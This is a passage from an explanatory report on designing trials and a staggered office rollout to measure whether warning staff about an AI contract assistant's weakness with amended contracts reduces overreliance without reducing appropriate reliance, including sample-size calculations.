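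Each person might answer 30 questions, 20 about contracts without amendments and 10 about contracts with them. The assistant's answers should be right for about 19 of the 20 unamended contracts and 6 of the 10 amended ones, to match its actual accuracy. Many earlier experiments used an AI that was wrong so often that almost any drop in reliance made people more accurate. Amended contracts would be more common in this trial than at work, so the researchers would have to weight the results by how common each type is at work.

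Passi and colleagues advise testing with actual users on relevant tasks, here purchasing staff and real contracts. Staff should see the assistant's answer from the start, as they do at work. Asking for their own answer first would make it easier to see who changed their mind, but it would prevent them from accepting the assistant's answer without forming their own. Staff can also answer a short set of questions without the assistant to measure how accurate they are alone.

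For each type of contract, the researchers would count how often people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. They would also record whether people opened the contract, asked the legal team or used another AI tool, and whether the final answer was right. They should count acceptance and checking separately, because someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it has not relied on the AI too little.

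If the disclosure works, people will accept fewer wrong answers about amended contracts and just as many right answers about the others. If acceptance falls by similar amounts on both types of contract, the disclosure has only made people more cautious. Afterwards, the researchers should ask people what the warning was about, which none of the antidepressant studies did. This could show whether people who became too cautious had forgotten which contracts the warning covered.

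### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people in the group with no disclosure act on 90% of the assistant's answers about contracts without amendments, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 85%. For two groups of equal size, the number of independent decisions needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.85. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680.

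Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything. If each person makes m decisions and ρ is the correlation between them, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes 20 decisions per person.

| Correlation (ρ) | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 100 |
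| 0.2 | 3,280 | 165 |
| 0.3 | 4,580 | 230 |

With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs at least 137 people, however many questions each person answers. The researchers would also want to compare each of the three disclosures with no disclosure, and a standard correction for three comparisons (Bonferroni) raises the 680 to about 910. The whole trial would then need about 880 people.

That is much larger than the average of 309 participants in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A study of 309 people split into four groups could reliably detect only falls of about 7.5 points or more, under the same assumptions but without the correction.

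The benefit is easier to detect than the harm. If the disclosure cuts acceptance of wrong answers about amended contracts from 60% to 45%, detecting the drop takes only about 170 independent decisions in each group, or about 70 people in each group who each see four wrong answers. A small experiment can therefore detect the benefit and miss the spillover. This is one reason to be cautious about AI experiments that reported fewer accepted errors and no significant loss elsewhere.

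A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that there was no spillover. The researchers should compare the confidence interval with the break-even point. If the interval runs from no change to a fall of 4 points, the disclosure is very unlikely to do net harm through lost reliance. If it extends to a fall of 15 points, the trial has not settled the question.

Final accuracy is the most important outcome, but it is a poor basis for choosing the sample size because the disclosure can raise it by little more than one point in this example. Distinguishing 95% from 95.5% would take about 28,000 independent decisions per group. Measuring the changes for each type of contract and calculating their combined effect is more practical.

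### A staggered release as a field test

A trial that lasts an hour can't show whether people still heed a warning after two months. To test that, the company could release the disclosure to its offices at different times, in a random order. With 12 offices, two might get it in week 3 and two more every second week, until all have it by week 13. Each office keeps the general warning until it gets the disclosure.

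Regulators usually issue a drug warning to everyone on the same day, so researchers have to guess what would have happened without it. In a staggered release, offices still waiting for the disclosure show what is happening without it in the same week. If a newspaper story about AI errors makes all staff more cautious, use should fall in both sets of offices. A simple model is:

reliance in an office in a given week = the office's usual level + the change common to all offices that week + *e* × (1 if the office has the disclosure, 0 if not)

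The company would estimate *e*, the effect of the disclosure, separately for contracts with and without amendments. The effect should be clearly negative for contracts with amendments and close to zero for those without. An extra term for the number of weeks since each office got the disclosure would show whether the effect fades.

Randomising offices is better than randomising individuals, because colleagues tell each other about warnings. But offices differ, and a few large offices provide much less evidence than you would expect from the number of contracts they handle.

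Software logs show how often staff overrule the assistant but not whether they were right to do so. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a US government pilot that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. That means the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Judging whether the reviewers or the AI were right would require an independent review of the cases. For the contract assistant, lawyers could check a random sample of answers without knowing which offices had the disclosure.

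A staggered release is unsuitable for a warning about an urgent danger, because some people would wait weeks to hear about it. The company should instead warn everyone at once, then stagger the release of improved wording.

The company should also keep the same model throughout, or update every office in the same week. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a new model for the effect of the disclosure. If an update fixes the problem with amendments, the company can withdraw the warning in stages too, and measure how long staff take to start relying on the assistant for those contracts again.
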